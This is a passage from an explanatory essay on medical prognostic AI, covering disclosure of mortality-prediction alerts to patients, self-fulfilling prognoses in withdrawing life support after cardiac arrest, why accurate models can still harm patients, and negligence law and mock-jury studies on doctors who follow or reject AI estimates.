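Another exception concerns doctors who have no good reason to trust the system. Cohen compares relying on such a system to consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Doctors don't need to understand how a model works, just as they don't need to explain how aspirin works, but they do need good reason to believe that the model works. Penn had tested its model on its own patients. A hospital that installed an index without independent validation would find it harder to argue that its doctors had good reason to trust it.

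The last exception is AI that a hospital adopts to save money rather than improve care. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinics whose pay depends on performance measures may find interventions like theirs useful. If a hospital used alerts mainly to reduce spending on late chemotherapy, its patients would have a stronger claim to be told about them.

Even then, a patient who sued would have to show that the doctor's silence changed their decision and harmed them. That would be difficult if the doctor had withheld only the reason for starting a conversation.

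### Whether doctors have a moral duty to disclose

A doctor can have a moral duty where there is no legal one. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, considers four arguments for a moral duty to disclose this use and rejects them all.

The first is that AI exposes patients to risks, such as errors in new settings and bias against some groups. Hatherley replies that a hospital should fix or withdraw an unsafe system, and that asking patients to accept the danger shifts responsibility onto them. He also sees a double standard, since doctors do not warn patients about their own biases. Critics answer that doctors may be less alert to a machine's errors. Hatherley counters that experts often distrust algorithms and prefer their own judgement. The evidence is mixed. In the experiment with a false AI classification, doctors kept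 believing the label after seeing 60 outcomes that contradicted it.

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm make a second argument, that patients have a right to refuse AI because they may have rational concerns about its effect on society. Patients can't use this right if they don't know about the AI. Hatherley thinks the right is far too broad, because it would also let patients refuse any other practice they had rational concerns about, including the way insurers manage care. He adds that hospitals could not afford to run a second, AI-free service. This objection about cost has little force against the Penn alerts, because doctors could already stop the reminders about a patient by ticking a box, and a hospital could offer patients the same choice at almost no cost.

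The third argument is that the use of AI is material because many patients would decide differently if they knew about it. Hatherley replies that patients' preferences alone cannot create a duty to disclose. Even if patients in a homophobic society would reject a gay doctor, he argues, the doctor would have no duty to tell them about being gay. He also objected that there was no evidence that people distrust doctors who use AI. Rossi and colleagues' survey has since provided some, although the effect on whether people would follow the doctor's advice was smaller.

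*Materiality and practicality* (2024), a published response, agrees that disclosure should not be mandatory, at least not upfront, but finds problems with Hatherley's replies on materiality. It also raises a democratic argument: if most people want doctors to disclose their use of AI, that may be reason enough to require it. This is a good argument for passing a law, but a less convincing reason to blame a doctor who did not disclose AI use before such a law existed.

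The fourth argument concerns autonomy. An AI system can have built-in values, such as a preference for longer life over better quality of life, and a doctor may be unable to explain its output. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain values too, and that disclosing the use of an unexplainable system doesn't help the doctor explain it. His reply works less well when a patient asks, "Why are you bringing this up today?" At Penn, part of the true answer was often that the patient's name was on a list, and the doctor could say so without understanding how the gradient-boosting model worked.

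Hatherley also worries that hospitals could use disclosure to protect themselves by claiming that patients had been warned. That is a reason not to treat disclosure as a substitute for testing the model, but it doesn't justify keeping patients uninformed.

How much the patient needs to know depends on how the doctor uses the model. If an alert prompts a doctor to review the notes, and the doctor then decides to talk to the patient, the alert has done no more than a colleague's reminder would, and the patient loses little by not hearing about it. If the doctor passes on the model's estimate, or relies on it in describing the outlook, the patient needs to know where the estimate came from. Otherwise they cannot ask which patients it was based on or what it left out.

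### When the model is weak for patients like this one

The case for disclosure is stronger when a system is known to be less accurate for the patient's own group. Cohen gives the example of a breast cancer system trained on too few Black women, which might make worse recommendations for them but still be better than no system. He suggests that doctors might have to tell these patients that the system may be less accurate for them, much as they would explain that a drug has been tested mainly on a different cancer. Under the *Montgomery* test, the lower accuracy could itself be material.

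Cohen acknowledges that developers often do not know how well a model works in each group. When they do know, not using the model for groups where it works poorly may be better than giving a warning. Takvorian and colleagues left out clinicians who treated only leukaemia or bone marrow transplant patients, partly because the model performed less well for some of the excluded groups. Hatherley prefers this remedy, and it protects patients who would not have understood a warning.

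The Penn model tends to overestimate risk above 10%, which affects the patients it flags. Doctors can still use it to rank patients by risk, but a doctor who quotes one of its percentages to a flagged patient should add that the model tends to overestimate risk for people in that range.

### The Texas and California laws

Some states now require disclosure by statute. These laws never applied to Penn's trial, which ran in Pennsylvania before they existed, but they could apply to a hospital in Dallas that installed the same alerts today.

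Texas passed two relevant laws in 2025. The enacted text of Senate Bill 1188 requires practitioners who use AI "for diagnostic purposes" to disclose this to patients. The 2026 version of the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Artificial Intelligence in Electronic Health Record* defines those purposes to include "recommendations on a diagnosis or course of treatment" based on a patient's record.

The Penn model uses the patient's record, but forecasting death and prompting a conversation are neither diagnosis nor treatment. A patient's lawyer could reply that the purpose of the conversation is to influence treatment. The bill first introduced in the Texas Legislature covered AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes", and lawmakers later removed "or other", which favours the hospital's position. Still, a hospital would be unwise to rely on this, because penalties under the law run from $5,000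 to $250,000 per violation, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

The second law, House Bill 149, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, it requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with AI, and health care providers to do the same when they first provide a service. On a narrow reading, the Dallas hospital would not have to tell its patients anything, since they never interact with the model. But the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* advises members that both laws require them to disclose their use of AI in patient care. AGG's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* warns that violations can lead to fines and action against a provider's licence, so the broader reading is safer to follow.

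California's main disclosure law for health care, Assembly Bill 3030, has applied since January 2025 to generative AI that writes or speaks to patients about their clinical information. Such messages must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. The law would not cover the Penn alerts, because the Penn model generates no messages to patients, but it could apply if a hospital had a chatbot write to flagged patients and invite them to discuss their prognosis.

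### What a clinician could say

The Texas requirement to disclose at the start of care has an advantage that lawmakers may not have intended. If a hospital tells every new patient about the model, the notice reveals nothing about anyone's prognosis. A patient who first hears of it on the day they are flagged may conclude that a computer has predicted their death. The notice could be short:

> "Each week, a computer program looks through our patients' records and suggests who might benefit from a longer talk about their care. Your doctor decides whether to have that talk. You can ask us about the program at any time, or ask us not to use it for you."

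The last sentence should appear only if the hospital can honour it. Cohen warns that vague notices on forms can become an empty ritual, so the doctor should be ready to mention the program again when it matters. At a flagged appointment, a doctor who has read the notes and agrees with the alert could say:

> "I'd like to talk about what matters most to you, in case your illness gets worse. The program that looks through our records suggested this might be a good time, and I've read your notes and agree. It doesn't mean you're about to die. Most of the people it picks out are still alive months later. But it does pick out people who are more seriously ill, so I don't want to put this off. Is it all right if we talk about it now?"

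Most flagged patients are still alive, and the doctor says so because the patient might otherwise assume the worst. The doctor's next sentence keeps the reassurance from going too far. The doctor gives no percentage because the model's figures are too high for this group. If the patient asks how long they have, the doctor can describe worst-case, typical and best-case scenarios based on better evidence.

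Many patients would probably accept this much openness. In the survey that Takvorian and colleagues sent before appointments, 88% of the 1,166 people who replied wanted to know "all the details" from their care team. But almost half of those who received the survey did not reply, and people who want details about their illness may not want details about software. None of the trials tested whether mentioning the model makes patients more or less willing to talk. A hospital that already sends these alerts could find out by randomly assigning some of its doctors to mention the model and then asking patients how the conversation went.

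## Withdrawal of life support: when a prognosis brings about the outcome it predicts

A false alarm at Penn led at worst to an upsetting conversation, and the doctor could later see that the patient was still alive. In intensive care, a wrong prognosis can lead doctors to withdraw life support, and the patient's death then makes the prognosis look right.

A prognosis is self-fulfilling when it helps to bring about the outcome it predicts. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, who is 62 when his heart stops. Doctors restart it, but his brain has gone without oxygen and he is in a coma. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will ever find out.

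### How many patients might have recovered

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,391 adults treated in Pittsburgh who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 620 (26%) woke and left hospital alive. Another 867 (36%) died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological recovery, and 564 died of organ failure or a further cardiac arrest. The other 340 were brain dead or left hospital still unresponsive.

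Half of the withdrawals came within 76 hours of the arrest. Yet a quarter of the patients who woke took 91 hours or longer, so doctors may have withdrawn treatment from some patients before they had time to wake.

The researchers asked 38 international experts to review the cases of the 1,431 patients who died after withdrawal of life support, organ failure or another arrest. Three or four experts looked at each case, and each independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

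| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this estimate | All experts gave this estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 patients (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 patients (31.0%) | 70 patients (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 patients (14.2%) | 18 patients (1.3%) |

The paper's main finding, 63.8%, is less alarming than it sounds, because a patient counts towards it if just one expert estimated at least a 1% chance of recovery. The median estimate was below 1%. Nobody can check these estimates, and they could be wrong in either direction. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had gained their experience without seeing what happens when treatment continues.

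Better evidence comes from patients whose doctors kept treating them. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them (32.7%) had a good outcome, which meant moderate disability at worst.

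The researchers checked for four warning signs: absent eye reflexes, a severely abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), no response in the brain to nerve stimulation, and a high blood level of a substance that damaged nerve cells release. None of the 16 patients with two or more signs on their latest tests within 14 days had a good outcome. In larger studies in South Korea and Italy, where self-fulfilling prognoses were also unlikely, no patient with any recommended pair of signs had a good outcome. Some very poor prognoses are therefore correct, and not merely because doctors act on them.

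Earlier tests were less reliable. In the first week, one of the 15 patients with two or more signs had a good outcome, as did five of the 18 with one sign. The first EEG wrongly pointed to a poor outcome in 10% of the patients who recovered, whereas the last EEG within 14 days did so in none of them.

Goetze and colleagues also looked at 39 patients they had excluded because doctors withdrew treatment early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly with continued treatment, which suggests that most of the withdrawals were not premature. The danger is greater for patients whose tests give no clear answer. Of the 99 patients with enough test results by day 14, 67 had no warning signs, and about half of those still did poorly. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* describes another group, in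 which doctors limited treatment early in about a third of the patients with an unclear prognosis.

### What a model learns from these deaths

A developer who trains a model on such records must decide how to count a patient who died after withdrawal. *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Kurz and colleagues, 2023) compared two methods in 1,254 patients. One model counted these patients as having failed to wake, while the other censored them, treating it as unknown whether they would have woken later. For patients at higher risk of withdrawal, the first model's predictions were consistently more pessimistic.

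*Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2022) describes three sources of self-fulfilling prognoses besides past pessimism. Doctors and models can reinforce each other's errors, a model's own mistakes can start new self-fulfilling prognoses, and once-correct decisions can become self-fulfilling as medicine improves. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example of the third. Suppose a hospital stops offering an artificial lung to stem-cell transplant patients because a model puts their chance of survival below 10%. If the technology improves, the hospital won't notice that these patients could now benefit, because none of them receive it.

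### How a harmful model can look accurate

Hospitals usually monitor a model by checking whether its predictions remain accurate. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this check would miss harm to patients. Their set-up is deliberately simple:

1. Doctors have so far treated all patients alike, either giving everyone a treatment or giving it to no one.
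2. Developers use these patients' records to train a model. It divides patients into two groups by one yes-or-no fact and estimates each group's chance of an outcome.
3. Doctors choose a threshold and from then on treat only the group above it. The mix of patients stays the same.

A model can be both harmful and self-fulfilling. It is harmful if either group does worse after doctors start using it than before. It is self-fulfilling if its AUROC, which measures how well it separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't, stays the same or rises after doctors start using it.

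In the paper's example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. It then decides, because of the side effects, to treat only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited lose the treatment and die sooner, while the others keep a treatment that does little for them. The gap in survival between the groups widens, so the model ranks patients by survival more accurately than before.

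An invented group of 100 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest shows how the same thing can happen. A model gives the 60 patients with a favourable EEG a 60% chance of waking and the 40 with an unfavourable EEG a 20% chance. If treatment continues, both estimates are exactly right. The table compares this with two ways of using the model: withdrawing life support from the 40, or giving them a new treatment that doubles their chance of waking.

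| What doctors do | Favourable EEG: wake | Unfavourable EEG: wake | Total who wake | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue treatment for everyone | 36 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 44 | 0.69 |
| Withdraw treatment from the 40 | 36 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 36 | 0.81 |
| Give the 40 a new treatment | 36 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 52 | 0.60 |

Withdrawal causes eight deaths and raises the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.81. The number of correct forecasts also rises, from 68 to 76, if the hospital counts a forecast as correct when a patient with a favourable EEG wakes or one with an unfavourable EEG does not. The new treatment saves eight lives and lowers the AUROC to 0.60. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would therefore keep the withdrawal policy and might abandon the new treatment.

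The AUROC rises after withdrawal because the 40 patients with the worse outlook do even worse, while nothing changes for the 60 with the better outlook. A high AUROC before deployment doesn't rule out this harm, because it doesn't measure how much the treatment helps. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects. The AUROC can also rise when patients benefit. If nobody had received a helpful treatment before and doctors began giving it to the group with the better outlook, that group would do better and the AUROC would rise.

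### Why good calibration is not enough either

In this example, a calibration check would reveal the harm at first, because the model gave 40 patients a 20% chance of waking and none woke. But if the hospital then updated the model with the new records, the model would give such patients a 0% chance. It would be perfectly calibrated as long as doctors kept withdrawing their treatment.

The second result in the paper concerns a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it. For each group of patients:

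change in outcome rate = change in share treated × effect of treatment

If a model was calibrated before doctors began using it, its estimate for each group of patients equals that group's old outcome rate. If it is still calibrated afterwards, the same estimate equals the new rate, so the rate has not changed. Therefore, either doctors treat the group as they did before, or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome.

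Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions, but this goes too far when the treatment is futile. If intensive care cannot wake a patient, stopping it leaves the chance of waking at zero but spares the patient weeks on machines. A model that identified such patients would stay calibrated and still be useful.

The proof also relies on the simple set-up. In practice, doctors already withdraw treatment from some patients and not others, and a model that uses many facts can give quite different patients the same estimate. Harm to some could then cancel out benefit to others, so the model could remain calibrated even though outcomes had changed. The paper leaves these more complicated cases to future research.

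### The risk under past care and the risk with each option

Suppose the invented hospital's records come from a time when doctors withdrew life support from half of the patients with an unfavourable EEG, and that the two halves were otherwise alike. The chance of waking in the records is then:

(share continued × chance if continued) + (share withdrawn × chance if withdrawn) = (0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 0%) = 10%

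A model trained on these records would give a new patient a 10% chance. That figure is correct for the past patients as a group, but the new patient's chance is 20% if treatment continues and zero if it stops.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call the first kind of figure a risk "under current care" and the second a prediction under intervention. They describe a model that was meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, but they had done well because hospitals had often given them intensive care. Sending them home would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

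Adding treatment to the model's inputs does not solve the problem, because doctors did not choose past patients' treatments at random. For example, a New Zealand model estimates that one woman who takes blood pressure tablets has an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If her doctor changes the entry to "no tablets", the estimate falls to 8%. The difference is probably due to past high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, rather than harm from the tablets.

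Patients who ask "What are my chances?" usually have a decision to make, so they need to know their chances with each option. A patient whose treatment is already settled may only want to plan ahead. For that purpose, the risk under past care is good enough, provided their own care will be similar. The one-year figure for the 71-year-old woman with heart failure was an estimate of risk under past care, so she could not have used it to predict what would happen if she stopped her tablets.

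### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is for developers to state which treatment an estimate assumes, for example "the chance of waking if life support continues for at least four weeks". Van Geloven and colleagues want guidelines for reporting prediction models to require this. Stating the assumption helps doctors avoid misusing an estimate, but it cannot turn a risk calculated under past care into a prediction of what would happen if a particular treatment were given.

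Causal models are meant to make that conversion. They need records of when treatment started and stopped, and of everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Censoring patients after withdrawal is a partial attempt, but it assumes that they would have done as well as similar patients who stayed on treatment. If doctors withdrew treatment from patients who looked sicker in ways that nobody recorded, the estimates will be too optimistic. If doctors always withdraw treatment after a particular test result, there are no similar patients who stayed on treatment to learn from. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, but this leaves the model with less data.

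Randomised trials avoid many of these problems. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. This shows whether using the model helps patients overall, but not what one patient's chance would be with and without treatment. Trials that randomly assign the treatment itself can provide this information, although they are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see.

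In intensive care, doctors can also wait. Under European guidelines from 2025, as summarised in *The neurological phoenix*, they should wait at least 72 hours, predict a poor outcome only if at least two signs agree, and keep observing patients whose outlook is unclear. Doctors have often acted sooner. Lagebrant, in *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest*, analysed 1,829 patients from an international trial. Doctors withdrew treatment from the same share of patients with and without a formal prognostic assessment (36%), but the median time to withdrawal was 141 hours with an assessment and 53 hours without one. Some of the early withdrawals were for reasons other than brain damage.

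Waiting gives patients more time to wake and makes the tests more reliable. It also means more days of intensive care, which some patients would not have wanted, and some will survive with severe disabilities. A mistaken prognosis can still go undetected, because once life support is withdrawn, whether on the second day or in the second week, no one can find out whether the patient would have recovered.

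### What to tell a family

Suppose Hans is still in a coma five days after his arrest, with one warning sign and otherwise unclear tests. His doctor could tell his daughter:

> "We don't know yet whether your father will wake up. One of his tests is a bad sign, but it isn't enough to be sure. In a German study, 18 people had one bad sign in the first week, and their doctors kept treating them. A year later, five of them had recovered well enough to walk without help. The other 13 had died or needed a lot of care. If we stopped treatment now, he would almost certainly die, and we'd never know whether he could have recovered. I'd like to continue and repeat the tests next week. Can you tell me what he would think about living with a serious disability?"

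The doctor says that treatment continued in the study, so the daughter knows which option the numbers describe. Five out of 18 is a rough guide because, allowing only for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 53%. It may also be too hopeful, because the study left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment early, and those patients tended to have worse test results. If the daughter asks how reliable the figure is, the doctor should explain both limitations.

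The last question matters because nobody is obliged to continue treatment just because recovery is possible. Elmer and colleagues point out that families can ethically decide to stop even then, for example because the patient would not have accepted the likely quality of life. The doctor should then give that as the reason, and not tell the family that Hans had no chance of recovery.

If next week's tests show a second warning sign, the doctor can say that researchers have followed patients with two such signs whose treatment continued, and none recovered well. That is much stronger evidence than "patients like him don't survive", which may be true only because doctors stopped treating those patients.

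## Mock juries and negligence law: the doctor who follows or rejects the estimate

Suppose Hans's doctors had stopped his life support because a model gave him almost no chance of waking, and his daughter later came to believe the model was wrong. To win a negligence claim, she would have to prove that the doctors fell below the standard of care and that this failure probably caused his death. A patient whose doctor ignored a sound estimate would also have to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this probably caused the patient harm.

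No court is known to have decided whether a doctor was negligent for following or rejecting an AI's prognosis. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) notes that very few cases about harm from any kind of AI have reached the courts. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* reports little evidence of claims about software in the United States. One of the few American rulings, *Sampson v. HeartWise*, concerned the developer of software for preventing heart disease. Black's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports that the court held that the developer owed no duty of care over diagnoses, because its licence left final responsibility for them with the clinic. For now, the general law of negligence is the best guide to a doctor's position.

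### Bolam, Bolitho and American custom

The English test for medical negligence comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient was severely injured by convulsions during electric shock treatment, after doctors neither gave him a relaxant drug nor held him down. Doctors disagreed about whether these precautions were necessary, and his claim failed because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what his doctors had done. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court stopped applying this test to the disclosure of risks, but the test still applies to diagnosis and treatment.

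In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the judges added the limit that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis. Experts who defend a practice must have weighed its risks against its benefits. The case concerned a child who died after a doctor failed to put in a breathing tube, and the claim failed.

Guidelines often settle what counts as responsible practice. Berz explains that a doctor who follows guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, usually has strong evidence that they acted reasonably. A doctor who departs from it needs to explain why.

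American law has traditionally judged physicians by professional custom. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) quotes a definition under which a physician must "exercise the skill and knowledge normally possessed" by other physicians. Each side calls its own medical experts to describe normal practice, and a jury decides between them. Some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done, which lets a jury find that the whole profession's practice is outdated.

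Under either country's test, doctors are unlikely to have a duty to use a model that hardly any of them use, but if most specialists come to rely on it, a doctor who ignores it will need a good reason.

### One estimate, four situations

George, an invented patient, is 70 and has lung cancer that has spread. His hospital's model gives him a 70% risk of dying within six months if he continues chemotherapy. His oncologist can follow the estimate and advise him to stop, or reject it and advise him to continue, and George will take the advice either way.

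In this example, the estimate is right if 70 out of 100 patients like George would die within six months on treatment. It is wrong if a new drug, introduced after the model's training data were collected, works so well on his type of tumour that only 30 would die.

| Oncologist's response | Estimate | What happens to George | Prospects of a negligence claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it | Right | Stops treatment and dies after four months | Very poor |
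| Follows it | Wrong | Stops treatment and dies after four months | Depends on whether relying on the model was reasonable |
| Rejects it | Right | Continues treatment and dies after two months of an infection it caused | Poor if other responsible oncologists would also have continued |
| Rejects it | Wrong | Continues treatment and lives for two years | None, because he suffered no harm |

If the oncologist follows the estimate, George dies after four months whether the estimate was right or wrong, so his family might never suspect a mistake.

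If they did sue over the wrong estimate, the court would consider what the oncologist knew or should have known that day. If the model's instructions included a warning that its data did not cover patients taking the new drug, an oncologist who relied on it anyway would be hard to defend. If there was no warning and NICE had recommended the model, relying on it was probably reasonable, and the claim against the oncologist would fail even though the advice shortened George's life by months or years.

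When the oncologist rejects a correct estimate, continuing the chemotherapy is weak evidence of carelessness. Overruling a correct diagnosis is a mistake about the patient's illness, but a doctor can accept a prognosis and still recommend treatment. The estimate implies that 30 out of 100 patients like George live beyond six months, and he might reasonably have wanted to try for that. The family's claim would be stronger if the oncologist had never looked at the estimate, or had told George that his outlook was good.

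An oncologist who ignores the model for no reason faces no claim if George does well, because negligence law compensates harm. Careless decisions that turn out well are a matter for employers and regulators.

### Whether a better model creates a duty

Berz argues that a model's better statistical performance does not, by itself, oblige doctors to use it or follow its recommendations. Average accuracy can hide poor results in some groups, such as patients with rare conditions, and a model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. The burden of adopting AI also matters, and the NHS lists 29 compliance steps, 20 of them legally required.

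On this account, a duty to use a model arises only when three conditions hold:

1. Regulators have approved the model as a medical device.
2. A body such as NICE has endorsed it, which requires evidence that it is effective and worth its cost as well as safe.
3. Doctors can find out beforehand what it is for, what data it was trained on and where it performs poorly.

A duty to follow a particular output also requires that the model suit the patient and that the doctor be able to understand, in clinical terms, why it produced that result. Even then, the doctor may depart from the output but must give a reason beyond mere unease, such as that the patient falls outside the group the model was designed for.

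The argument about individual doctors is the least convincing part. English negligence law compares a doctor with an ordinary competent colleague, so a doctor who is unusually bad at prognosis cannot use that as a defence. Such a doctor has more reason than most to use a good model. A doctor's own skill matters more when the court considers whether using the model would have changed the decision.

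The requirement for an explanation can also be challenged, as Cohen's comparison with aspirin suggests. Berz replies that drugs have passed clear tests of safety and effectiveness, which current approval of AI does not guarantee. That fairly describes most models, but it implies that a model that passed such tests could be trusted in the same way. If randomised trials showed that patients did better when doctors used a certain model, it would be harder to excuse a doctor for ignoring it merely because its reasoning was obscure.

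Berz's practical proposal is modest and useful. Alongside the percentage, the screen would show the facts that most affected it, an uncertainty interval, and a warning if the patient differs from those in the training data. Such a warning might have alerted George's oncologist to the new drug.

In a 2019 passage that Berz quotes, Michael Froomkin and colleagues go further, predicting that malpractice law will require the use of a machine in some areas of diagnosis once it is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians. Their prediction has a sound basis in how standards develop, because a defence expert would struggle to justify choosing the method that misses more cancers. Berz accepts that using a reliable model could become ordinary practice. The disagreement is about whether proof of greater accuracy is enough to create that requirement before a body such as NICE has acted.

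The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, considered the question in July 2026. Its legal statement gives the example of an AI that is effective at finding tumours. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that a radiologist might be criticised for not using the AI, especially without a logical reason. The statement is not binding, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that courts have so far said little on the subject.

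A duty to use AI is harder to justify for prognosis than for finding tumours. Forecasts take longer to check, and even a more accurate forecast of death does not show which treatment to give. FAHR-Face would not qualify on either view, because nobody has tested its survival scores against doctors' own predictions.

### Missing records

A family suing over George's treatment would need to know what the model estimated, which facts it used, and how the oncologist interpreted the estimate. If nobody saved that information, the court would have to decide which side the missing record should count against.

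In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the Court of Appeal judged the claimant's evidence generously and the employer's critically. Berz argues that courts could treat missing AI records in the same way when the hospital or developer had a duty to keep them. The patient would still bear the burden of proof, but the party that controlled an opaque system would no longer benefit from its opacity.

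This argument depends on a duty to keep the record. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the missing evidence was a log of telephone calls, and the judge refused to draw the conclusion the claimant wanted because nobody had been obliged to keep the log. Doctors do have a duty to keep clinical records, under the General Medical Council's guidance among other rules, but it is less clear whether that duty covers every output of a model running in the background. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but a family may not sue until years after a death.

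Mandagere points out that experts can sometimes fill gaps by experiment, so a court may not need to guess what the model estimated. If the hospital has kept George's data and the version of the model it used that day, an expert can run that version on his data again. If an update has replaced that version, the new one may give a different figure.

No experiment can show how the oncologist reasoned. Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians who consult chatbots record why they used one, what they asked, how the answer applied to the patient and why they agreed with it. For George, a short note would be enough: "Model gives 70% risk of death at six months. Trained before the new drug, so probably too high for him. Discussed, and he wants to continue." The note would help the oncologist show that the decision was reasonable, and would also help George's next doctor.

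### How mock jurors judge the doctor

American juries have not yet decided such cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to imagine being jurors. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in all four versions. The 1,356 people in the analysis each read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating implies less risk of liability.

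In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case, so the physicians stood in for those experts.

| Dose the doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
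|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The 2026 paper prints one of the physicians' ratings as 60.07, an obvious misprint for 6.07.)

The ratings do not support legal scholars' earlier warning that following unusual advice from an AI would increase a doctor's risk of liability. The scholars had reasoned that courts favour standard care. In 2020, people judged a doctor who gave five times the normal dose on an AI's advice slightly more favourably than one who gave the normal dose against its advice. In the later samples, the two ratings did not differ significantly. Every group judged doctors who rejected an AI's recommendation of standard care least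 favourably.

Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a successful replication. The pattern is similar, but the effect was much smaller. When the AI recommended the standard dose, rejecting its advice lowered the average rating by 1.9 points in 2020 and by 0.7 in 2023. The researchers also conclude that German physicians, like the public, take account of both the AI's advice and standard care. The evidence for this is thin, because the physicians rated the two doctors who followed the AI almost equally. They may have given more weight to the AI.

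Jurors also seem to blame doctors for missing something that an AI found. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 50% of participants held the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% did when the AI had found it. For the lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something a correct AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI.

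Telling participants about the AI's mistakes removed the effect. When they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, only 48.8% held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed the AI had found. This is reasonable, since a radiologist should doubt an alarm that is wrong half the time. A doctor who rejects a risk estimate could similarly point to evidence that the model is poorly calibrated for such patients, if the hospital has checked for this.

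The team's next experiment, published in 2026, looked at how radiologists work with AI. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors, in two groups, considered another missed brain bleed. The mistake and the harm were the same for both groups, but almost 75% thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care after reviewing the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. If people judge prognoses similarly, doctors who write down their own estimate before looking at the model's may also be easier to defend.

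These experiments show how people react to a short written story, not what the law requires. Real jurors hear opposing experts, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case together. In England, a judge decides negligence claims without a jury. The findings still have some practical value, because most American malpractice claims settle and lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

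None of the experiments involved a prognosis. Jurors who know that a patient died might treat even a sound risk estimate of 30% as a warning that the doctor ignored, but nobody has tested this.

The results also give doctors no reason to follow an estimate they believe is wrong, because Tobia and colleagues measured how people judge a doctor after harm has happened. A doctor who is confident that a recommendation would hurt the patient can prevent both the harm and the lawsuit by rejecting it.

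### When survival was already unlikely

A patient who proves carelessness must also prove that it caused harm. English courts decide what would have happened on the balance of probabilities, so they treat an outcome as certain if it was more than 50% likely and disregard it otherwise. A survival estimate can therefore decide a case.

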